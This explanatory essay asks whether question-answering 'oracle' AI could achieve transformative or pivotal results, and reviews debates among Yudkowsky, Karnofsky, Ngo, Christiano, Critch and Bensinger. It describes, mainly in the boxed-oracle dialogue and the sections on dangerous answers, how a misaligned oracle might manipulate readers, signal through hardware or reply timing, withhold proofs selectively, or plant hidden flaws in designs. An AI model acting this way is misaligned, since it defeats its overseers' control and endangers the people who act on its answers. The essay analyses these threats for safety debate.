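# Could AI that only answers questions deliver transformative or pivotal results?

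## What is an answer-only AI, and what would count as a transformative or pivotal result?

An answer-only AI, usually called an oracle, is one whose only output is answers to questions. People read the answers, check them as far as they can, and decide what to do with them. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, but the debate concerns oracles that would know more than any human expert in fields such as biology, engineering or strategy. Supporters hope that such a system could provide much of the benefit of very capable AI while people still take every action. Critics, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, reply that an answer strong enough to change the world's strategic situation is unsafe to read or to build, so any answer safe enough to trust would change too little.

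Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe answer-only AI as a form of confinement. The makers shut a possibly dangerous AI in a "box" and leave it a single output channel for answering questions. They add that even a perfect box leaves a problem, because the answers themselves affect the world.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In the tenth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the oracle with three other types of AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may lie far in the future. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", in Bostrom's words as quoted by a reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*.

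The labels "oracle", "genie" and "sovereign" distinguish AIs by how much control people have over each step, while "tool" describes how a system works internally. An oracle may therefore be a tool, or it may be an agent that would act in the world, observe the results and choose its next step if its makers had not limited it to answering questions.

Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle. He argued that if a genie's makers plan to confine it physically, they might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. But he did not consider the ranking settled, because an oracle can give its operator great power and each type can more or less imitate the others. For example, a genie or sovereign that describes its plan and waits for approval is close to an oracle.

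### How much an answer leaves to the AI

An oracle can in principle give any kind of answer, so much depends on which kinds people allow. One rough measure of how much they allow is the number of possible answers the AI can choose from.

An AI that can answer only yes or no chooses one bit of output. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider longer lists of permitted answers; a list of 1,024 gives the AI ten bits. The AI chooses far more of the text when it writes a formal proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but a simple program can check every step. If people choose the theorem beforehand and destroy the proof after the check, they learn only that the theorem holds.

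Even a short prediction can influence what people do. If an oracle forecasts that a share price will rise, investors who read the forecast may buy the share, and the forecast then helps cause the rise.

When the answer is a design, the AI decides the details of something people then build. A protein of 100 amino acids, with twenty options at each position, has about 10^130 possible sequences. Specifying one takes roughly 430 bits, and the chemist who makes the protein copies the AI's choice at every position. A full plan also specifies who does what and in which order, perhaps for years. When the answer is a program, a person only has to start it and the program then acts without them, so an oracle that writes the code of an agent has produced an agent.

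The measure covers only how much latitude the AI has, regardless of the stakes. A single "yes" to the question of whether to launch a missile can matter more than the complete design of a bridge.

### Transformative and pivotal results

Whether an oracle could achieve enough depends on the standard, and people often confuse the two standards in use. Holden Karnofsky set out the first in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for a grantmaker that was about to make AI risk a priority. Transformative AI, in his definition, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave three more detailed descriptions, any one of which would probably suffice:

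- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

An oracle would most naturally achieve transformative results through science. Karnofsky's examples include a system that analyses the literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and he allowed that the whole effect might come from a small number of fields. Taken literally, his first description fits an oracle badly, because an oracle cannot do its own laboratory work. But the general definition concerns effects, so an industrial revolution would still count if people did that work.

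The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, repeats this definition and adds that the transition would take much less time than the earlier ones. But Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Some writers also call any technology on the scale of electricity "transformative", which is a much lower bar.

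The second standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post that urges readers not to stretch the term, quotes his definition from Arbital, an online reference work. It defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky keeps the term narrow because almost any worthwhile project could be said to have some remote bearing on humanity's survival. He compares the future to a deck of cards dealt until an ace appears, where a red ace stands for a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace for one that ends in disaster. A card that shifted the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable without being pivotal.

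Arguments about oracles mostly use "pivotal" in a narrower sense, in which a pivotal act is a single action that durably prevents anyone from building an AI that would destroy humanity. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year, but it would not be pivotal in this sense because AI projects would continue. One cure might not equal the industrial revolution either, but an oracle that supplied hundreds of cures, crops and engines could meet Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI without stopping any AI project. It might even speed some up by making their owners richer.

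A result can also be pivotal without being transformative. Suppose an answer gave governments a permanent way to detect and halt every attempt to build a catastrophic AI. Using it would be pivotal, even if farms, hospitals and wages looked much the same a decade later.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that humanity could reach a safer path through many acts by many people and institutions, rather than through a single act. This would take more coordination but might require less extreme risk-taking. If this is right, an oracle's answers could contribute to a pivotal outcome even if no single answer secured it.

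### Why an oracle might need watching

A calculator needs no safeguards, but a more capable oracle might, because it could be misaligned. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. This can happen without malice, because makers reward what they can measure, and a system may learn to pursue a high score on that measure, or something that correlated with it during training.

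Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means serve very different goals. In the standard illustration, Arbital's *By Tag* describes how an AI aiming for diamonds, paperclips or human flourishing would in each case have subgoals such as improving itself quickly and refusing to shut down. More resources and fewer rivals help with nearly any goal. If the thesis holds for oracles, a misaligned oracle with an apparently harmless goal could still have reason to seek influence through its answers.

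A passively safe system is harmless because it is unable to do harm, which has the advantage that people don't need to know its goals or motives. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, one defender of oracles described them as "too unempowered to do us harm" and suggested giving an AI a fixed energy budget, too small for it to work out how to trick anyone. Another participant doubted that an AI would need much energy to threaten humanity. A budget small enough to prevent deception may also prevent the AI from working out a valuable answer.

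### The "tool AI" exchange of 2012

Many of these points came up in a public exchange in 2012, when Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded, was assessing the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

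Karnofsky compared an agent and a tool as two programs, in a passage that a reader republished as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both programs calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool only displays A, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool wherever they can separate calculating from acting, and that a tool has no wants and so no reason to deceive. He contrasted it with the institute's idea of an oracle, which he took to be an agent trapped in a box. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of a tool with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and lists two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person who sees the list can reject it.

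Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that most of the difficulty is hidden in the step of displaying the answer. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might not even be able to confirm that the protein folds as the oracle claims. If its makers required answers that people understand, the program would have to model its user and choose explanations by their effect on that user's beliefs, which would make the user's mind part of what the program is optimising. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

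He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. Gwern later made a separate argument about the pressure towards agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that removing the "execute" step leaves much of the work of specifying an AI's aims undone. It does not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and he did not claim that any particular failure was certain. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* who made much the same argument explicitly left open the possibility that the two differ in safety. Karnofsky's confidence rested on programs like Google Maps, which rank options without modeling how the driver will react to the screen. His argument applies to a far more capable system only if that system can also do its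 job without such a model.

### Three ways an answer could be dangerous

An answer may persuade, frighten or flatter its reader into an act that serves the AI's goal, as the reply about the disease does. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) state when a system can have an incentive of this sort. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the system's decision and the quantity it maximises. They then delete any information the decision does not need and look for a chain of arrows from an event to that quantity. The system can have an incentive to control the event if, and only if, such a chain exists. An oracle that scores points when its published forecasts come true can therefore have an incentive to control readers' reactions, because those reactions help determine the outcome, which determines the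 score.

An answer can also hide a harmful feature in the thing that people build from it. For example, a protein designed to shrink a tumour might do so and then, years later, cause harm that nobody tested for. Being immune to persuasion doesn't protect a reader from this, because protection depends on someone finding the feature in the design. A misaligned oracle might put it there on purpose, but an accidental flaw could do the same damage.

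An answer can also be harmful because it does what was asked. Suppose someone requests a pathogen that spreads quickly, and the oracle supplies one. Even if the oracle is honest and the design contains no surprises, a thorough check would only confirm that the weapon works. Bostrom noted that people could misuse an oracle that functions as intended. Answers requested with good intentions can carry the same risk. A plan to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth would have to prevail over people who want to continue, and the power that makes the plan pivotal could also make it harmful if other people used it, or if the same people used it for a worse purpose.

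The hardest question about answer-only AI is therefore whether any weak pivotal act exists. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could make possible, through answers that people could read, check and carry out without running into any of these harms. A transformative result is an easier goal, because it can build up from many modest answers, and people can try out each one before they rely on the next.

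## Does every restriction that makes an answer safe also make it useless?

Yudkowsky wrote a short dialogue on this question about an imaginary machine, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard set of axioms from which nearly all of mathematics follows. In the dialogue, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Each time Bob finds a danger in it, Alice restricts the machine to remove that danger, until Bob agrees that what remains might be safe but says it is now useless.

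### The provability oracle

Bob first worries that the makers may get the AI's goals wrong, so that it pursues something other than answering questions. He adds that the restriction makes the AI less useful even if it works. An AI that built its own nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) might protect people from other superintelligent AIs. An oracle could do the same only if someone asked it how to build such machines, and Bob sees little point in calling that AI an oracle. He would prefer a genie to an oracle that was only 0.01 per cent safer.

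Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. The AI can't run experiments or do anything else for itself, but people still get its answers. Bob suspects that the AI could use the currents in its transistors to send its own radio signals. So Alice runs it inside three layers of simulated computer and tells it nothing about the real hardware. This takes more computing time but has few other drawbacks.

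Bob then objects that the AI might manipulate the person who reads its answers. Alice would keep the AI ignorant of people. This limits the AI's usefulness far more, since an AI that knows nothing about humans can offer little help with medicine, law or politics. Bob also thinks it might still deduce a lot about humans from its own code. Alice limits the answer to a few bits. Bob notes that an AI can also send information by choosing when to reply, so she fixes the reply time.

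Alice would use the few bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world through the danger from AI. The answer would be useful, but nobody could check it, so a misaligned AI could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI. Alice hopes that the misaligned AI could not coordinate with an AI that does not exist yet, but Bob replies that it could.

Her last machine removes the need to trust the AI. People choose a theorem beforehand, and the AI looks for a formal proof of it from the axioms of ZF. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. Burning thermite then destroys the checker. If the checker has no bugs, a 1 guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms, but a 0 can mislead people because the AI may have found a proof and withheld it. Given twenty theorems it could prove, a misaligned AI could choose which proofs to withhold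 and so produce any of 2^20 (about a million) patterns of ones and zeros, but it could never get a false theorem accepted. Bob grants that the complete system might work.

Bob's remaining complaint is that the machine would have little value. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the prime numbers, and says it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob answers that this only adds to a common pool of knowledge. He estimates that if MIRI had always had the machine, its research would be a week or a month ahead, because most of the work is thinking up theorems. Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too, perhaps with the outline of a new AI design. Bob objects that this would reopen a rich communication channel, which the AI could use to slip a deadly flaw into the design.

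"Useless" here means "not pivotal". Mathematicians would still gain a great deal from learning which of their conjectures are true, even without the proofs. The restrictions also differ widely in how much usefulness they remove. Keeping the AI in a chamber on the Moon takes nothing away from a proof, whereas burning the proof destroys every new idea in it. The dialogue considers only one series of restrictions, so it cannot show that every safe arrangement is useless. Bob's estimate also comes from one small field. Engineers who want to know whether their program can ever crash already know which theorem they need.

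### Proofs, data and experiments

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued about how far an AI could go in mathematics before it became dangerous. Ngo thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with much the same mental equipment they use to chip handaxes and manipulate each other, and that Ngo was underestimating how much these tasks share. He compared them to driving cars of different colours, since nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones.

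Yet Yudkowsky thought theorem proving might be an exception, at least up to a point. If aliens offered a superintelligence with the right goals in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, he would try to build a "shallow mind". It would memorise huge numbers of patterns by practising on its own and combine them through deep search, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. He said that if a pivotal act needed only such proofs, this line of research would "immediately trump everything else".

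Ngo then brought up science, which Yudkowsky considered harder to make safe. A program can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. Designing an experiment also requires planning, because the AI must look for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

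An AI can avoid that last step if it only analyses data it did nothing to produce, such as data from a particle collider that people built and ran. Yudkowsky ranked this as more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science. However, he saw no pivotal act that needed only this ability, so he didn't think its relative safety made it useful for saving the world.

Ngo countered that influence on the world comes in degrees. He argued that an AI trained only to answer questions would lack traits such as long-term memory, because its training would not have rewarded them. When Yudkowsky asked what people would do with such a weakened AI, Ngo suggested alignment research, which aims to give AIs the goals their makers intend. Yudkowsky thought this required some of the most dangerous abilities, including writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. Ngo conceded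 that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific. He therefore made a stronger case for what a restricted AI might be able to do than for why that would be enough.

### The theorem provers of 2026

Strong theorem-proving AI was hypothetical in 2021. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

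One claimed result in the collection is related to Alice's example, the Riemann Hypothesis, which states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a much weaker statement among the claimed results, that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

Most of these answers reach people in a looser form than Alice's machine would allow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Human readers have to check the others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that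 stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more.

A Lean proof can still cause confusion. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Alice's users would never read a paper, but they would still have to make sure that the formal theorem they chose matches what they mean.

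So far, the documented effects of these proofs are mostly more mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, lists five papers that followed an earlier AI result from May, all in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions faster discoveries in medicine and engineering only as a possibility. Nobody has shown that any of these proofs shifted the balance of power between states or slowed an AI project.

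A theorem can affect security more directly in cryptography, because many codes rely on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. One of OpenAI's August results concerns the closest vector problem, which is related to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. But it proves that even approximate solutions are hard to find, so it breaks no code. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem. If the disproof holds up, faster algorithms exist than most experts believed, but they may still be too slow for practical use. Willison (2026) mentions a more direct case, in which Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses and spent $100,000 on computing. People have to read the results of that search to use them.

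This record gives Bob some support. People can read and build on OpenAI's proofs, which Alice would have burned, yet no strategic effect has appeared. But the evidence covers only a few months, and OpenAI was evaluating a model on mathematical problems that nothing suggests it chose for their power to make the world safer. Famous conjectures may be the wrong theorems to prove for that purpose.

The results also don't show whether a prover can be both strong and narrow, as Yudkowsky had thought possible, because the August proofs came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI was preparing as its next major general-purpose model.

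Bob's remark about thinking up theorems may already be out of date. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because the questions were very specific or ran against expert opinion. They suggested the model posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, an AI can now do part of the work that Bob found missing from Alice's machine and was afraid to let an AI do.

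### Why the act would have to be so large

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, explains why he would not settle for anything less than a pivotal act. The work is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. Items 5 to 7 rest on these premises:

1. Within months or a few years of the first AI that could destroy the world, other developers will be able to build one, and one of them will.
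2. Only a very large act can stop all of them.
3. No AI that can make so large an act possible is harmless merely because it is weak.

If all three hold, there are no weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act is burning every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train most AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required and does not advocate doing it.

*AGI Ruin* supports the first premise by predicting that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Mathematics partly fits this pattern, since Axios notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances of their own. But the premise also requires that at least one developer goes ahead and that nobody stops it. Yudkowsky accepts that restraint by all the powerful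 developers would buy time, but he thinks it would not remove the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

The second premise uses "large" to mean both having a large effect and requiring a lot of thought. Burning every GPU would have a large effect and would take a lot of thought to work out. An enforced treaty between all the major powers would also have a large effect, but diplomats already know how to write treaties, and the obstacle is getting the powers to agree. If an AI's answers helped them agree, a modest intellectual contribution could have a very large effect. Yudkowsky expects such help to fail. His example is an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thinks would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory. That example is weak, and it does not show that better kinds of help would fail.

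For the third premise, he reasons that if people could stop the other developers without AI, they could do it now. Since they cannot, they need an AI to work out something they were not close to working out themselves, and he concludes that such an AI would be dangerous. This overlooks AIs that surpass people at only one task. AlphaFold 2, which *AGI Ruin* mentions, predicts how proteins fold but cannot plan a takeover. People may also lack time rather than ability. A good researcher may be able to do any single step of a project that takes ten thousand researchers fifty years.

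Yudkowsky answers this in items 8 and 11. The best methods for solving the problems people want solved also tend to solve problems they would rather leave alone, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. And because it would be too expensive to train an AI through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, the AI would have to learn on easier tasks and apply what it learned to a very different one. Both points are reasons to doubt that an AI could design nanotechnology and stay narrow. They are weaker reasons when an AI's useful work resembles its training, as it may in theorem proving.

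An oracle raises a further difficulty for the third premise, because its defenders hope to make a powerful AI safe by confining it. Yudkowsky replies in item 10 that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape control even if it only produced outputs for them to look at. In items 28 to 30 he adds that people could not check its plans. The provability oracle limits this reply, since Bob granted that people might safely look at a single bit. The case against oracles that give richer answers depends on whether people can safely read and check those answers, and items 5 to 7 do not show that they can't.

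### Does the failure to name one prove that none exists?

In item 7 Yudkowsky writes that nobody in his community has named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists", and in item 11 he adds that people have looked. How much evidence a failed search provides depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a weak pivotal act exists and thinks the search had a 50 per cent chance of finding one if it did. After the search fails, the probability that one exists falls to one third. If the search had a 90 per cent chance instead, the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

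The search may not have been so thorough. In the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a defender of pivotal acts concedes that "there just hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate" about the alternatives. Some candidates may also be secret. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely than melting all GPUs but was also politically unacceptable, and he did not name it. He never suggested that this act was weak, but if he keeps his preferred proposal to himself, others may too.

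On the other hand, naming a possible weak pivotal act should be easier than carrying it out. Someone can explain how an oracle's result would stop every dangerous project without knowing how the oracle would produce it, yet Yudkowsky reports that many clever-sounding proposals fail when he asks for this explanation. Their failure is a good reason to expect that weak pivotal acts are rare or absent, but not nearly enough to justify his certainty.

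### Many acts instead of one

Some critics reject the demand for a single decisive act. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*, calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He argues that aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. They could also use up the "free energy", or easy opportunities, that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

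Christiano also disputes how AIs will come to do impressive work. He expects them to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. An AI would then not need to make the leap that item 11 assumes, from safe exercises to nanotechnology. Christiano acknowledges that he states most of these disagreements without argument. Only some of them help the case for oracles. An oracle can supply research or evidence of danger, but using up the easy opportunities in an economy would probably require AIs that act.

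Christiano also finds the usual pivotal acts politically unrealistic. A laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary influence on policy has a better chance, though he agrees with Yudkowsky that an agreement not to build powerful AI would be difficult to reach and that countries have often failed at such coordination even when the stakes were clear.

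The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a related objection in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He accepts that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets other projects continue. But he denies that the first laboratory with a safe AGI must therefore shut down the others by force. Well before that point, the laboratory could show influential outsiders abilities they had thought impossible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. A laboratory that plans to attack its competitors would also frighten them into racing harder. One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts mostly doubt that institutions such as the United Nations will listen.

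In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes item 7, agrees with most of it and takes it as a reason to prefer many acts to one. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies could design, build and install the parts separately. In reply, Yudkowsky asks who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries that refused would face. He says he talks about burning GPUs so that the frightening part stays in view.

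That reply weakens the example more than the idea of a shared process. States already inspect one another's weapons under treaties without a world dictatorship, although a treaty on AI would have to cover far more sites. Another commenter on Critch's first post wrote that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. An oracle restricted to weaker, safer answers would therefore leave more of the work to governments. Christiano has little confidence in governments either, and writes that COVID-19 lowered his hopes that humanity would rise to such a challenge.

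## Is a powerful plan or design dangerous no matter who writes it?

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) argues that almost any plan able to achieve something hard enough would be deadly to carry out, whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it. If he is right, an oracle with no hostile aims could still give people a plan that kills them. People who hope to use an oracle's plans usually worry about its motives instead, and expect the plans to be safe to follow if the AI wants nothing.

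### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger uses "plan" to mean a sequence of actions, including thoughts and pieces of text, that pushes the world toward a state that is hard to reach. His example of a hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain that runs faster than the original.

Suppose someone could draw a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down in a formal language, with plans weighted by their length. All that anyone knows about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to execute it would, with very high probability, kill all humans. He gives three reasons:

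1. Emulation is so hard that a successful plan usually has to gain a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
3. Humans are both a resource and a threat. A plan could put their bodies, food, water, air and sunlight to other uses, and they might build a rival superintelligence that follows a different plan.

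He concludes that "the danger is in the cognitive work" and in the task itself, rather than in some special feature of agents. He allows that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not. He suggests that people find this odd because nearly every impressive plan they have seen came from other humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking.

In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger applies the point to AIs that only produce text. Such an AI can steer the world if people act on what it writes. The people who do the physical work for it are its "actuators", like a robot's motors, and they may not understand the plan well enough to stop before a dangerous step.

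Bensinger's second reason fits his random draw less well than it seems. The draw includes only plans that work, so greater reliability doesn't directly make a plan more likely to be drawn. If the weighting favours short plans, as such weightings normally do, extra steps lower a plan's chance. If each extra bit of length halves that chance, a harmful plan ten bits longer than a harmless one is about a thousand times less likely to be drawn. Such harmful plans would dominate only if they outnumbered harmless ones by more than a thousand to one.

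There may well be that many dangerous plans. A plan that starts with taking control of huge resources can probably still succeed if many of its details change, so it has many working variants. Some of the shortest plans may also be to build a powerful AI and leave the rest to it. But Bensinger gives no count, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

### How much depends on the source of the plan

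Nobody would choose a plan at random, so Bensinger needs a further claim about AI. He says that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes in a footnote that neither comparison describes machine learning particularly well. He argues that people trust everyday plans because the plans are weak or because human minds produced them, and that neither will be true of plans from powerful AI.

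An invented example shows how much rests on this further claim. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the plans that would work are harmful, so there are 999 harmful plans for every harmless one. A random draw is then harmful 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose an AI favours harmless plans, and each of them is *r* times as likely to come up as each harmful one. The probability that the AI's plan is harmful is

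999 / (999 + *r*).

If *r* is 10,000, this is about 9 per cent. The table gives the result for other values of *r*, and for a world where harmful plans are a thousand times more dominant.

| How much the AI favours each harmless plan | If 99.9% of working plans are harmful | If 99.9999% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (random draw) | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 9% | 99% |
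| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 50% |

Training can produce preferences far stronger than a million to one. Nearly every possible string of twenty English words is gibberish, yet language models hardly ever write gibberish. So although bad plans greatly outnumber good ones, that is little evidence of what an AI will write.

Grammar is an easy case, however, because the training text contains billions of correct sentences. There is no comparable collection of successful plans for whole-brain emulation, and nobody can safely test a plan by carrying it out, because a bad one could kill people. Bensinger similarly says that developers cannot train an AI not to kill people by showing it real examples of AIs killing people.

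Even a 9 per cent risk would be intolerable if the harm were human extinction. If people carried out ten such plans without checking them, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one was harmful would be about 61 per cent.

To estimate *r* reliably, researchers would need to know how often a trained AI picks a harmless plan over a harmful one when both would work. They can measure this on easy tasks, where they can see what each plan leads to. They would then need reason to think the preference holds on tasks as hard as emulation, where they can't see the consequences. They would also need to know whether the AI prefers plans that are harmless or plans that look harmless to the people who rated its training examples. The two preferences produce the same behaviour until the AI can write plans that its raters misjudge.

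### Can people select the rare good plans?

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) discusses a search for a plan to cure cancer in which most of the plans likely to work involve acquiring resources. In the comments, jsteinhardt doubted that the exact rarity of good plans matters much. If one plan in a hundred is good, finding it takes about 7 bits of selection, which means halving the set of candidates seven times. If only one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33 bits. He thought existing methods of training AIs on human judgments could supply that much.

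Another user, habryka, replied that people might need ten hours to think through the consequences of a single plan. If one plan in a hundred million is good, they would spend about 100,000 years before they saw the first good one. jsteinhardt answered that people can compare two bad plans, say which is better, and let the AI move in that direction, without first seeing a good plan. Researchers had used such comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, although its early attempts were not close to a backflip.

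habryka agreed that comparisons help, but was not sure they help much. He had also pointed out that an AI may propose bad plans for a reason that is hard to remove. A Go program that loses 99.999 per cent of its games against an expert program does not become a champion just because someone selects its luckiest games.

The backflip example favours jsteinhardt's argument because anyone watching can tell which of two attempts came closer. Raters who compare two plans for whole-brain emulation see only descriptions. They can steer the AI away from harms they recognise, which is valuable, but the AI also learns from each comparison what they fail to notice.

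### Are trained networks anything like random draws?

Some readers of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected to the comparison. The AI researcher Quintin Pope called Bensinger's intuition about training "wildly wrong". Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. Pope argued that anyone can describe such a process, or even human learning, as a random draw with some weighting. The description predicts disaster only if the weighting favours disastrous plans, and Pope saw no reason to think that training weights plans by their length in a formal language.

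Another commenter pointed to research suggesting that training does resemble a random draw. It found that trained networks tend to behave much like networks found by trying random settings until one fits the data. But this draw is from networks that fit the training data, much of which people wrote, rather than from plans that achieve emulation, as in Bensinger's argument. A network that fits human writing may well produce plans that resemble human plans, so the research may not support Bensinger.

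One participant went much further and said that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all", because they learn from human text and develop internal representations like those in the language areas of the brain. A critic replied that the same reasoning would make an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power human-like too, even though it could learn from the same data without thinking anything like a person. More importantly for oracles, the participant then conceded that two agents with exactly the same knowledge of the world can still make opposite plans because they want different things, and that humans themselves are not reliably aligned with one another.

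A commenter more sympathetic to Bensinger suggested a better version of his argument. In this version, human biology and culture give human plans unusual properties, and large networks lack many of the features that produce them, so an AI's plans will differ from human plans more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, because a plan can be very unlike anything a person would write and still leave everyone alive. Pope thought that the evidence slightly or moderately favours the view that networks and brains learn in similar ways, but that "no extreme position is warranted".

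Bensinger argued that an AI that imitates people can predict them without being like them, just as a weather model needn't be like a cloud. That is a fair warning about the system's internal workings. But someone who asks an oracle how a team of good biologists would tackle a problem mainly needs an accurate prediction. An accurate prediction would be a plan the team might have written, whatever process produced it. It would be no cleverer than the team's own plan, though it might be ready years sooner.

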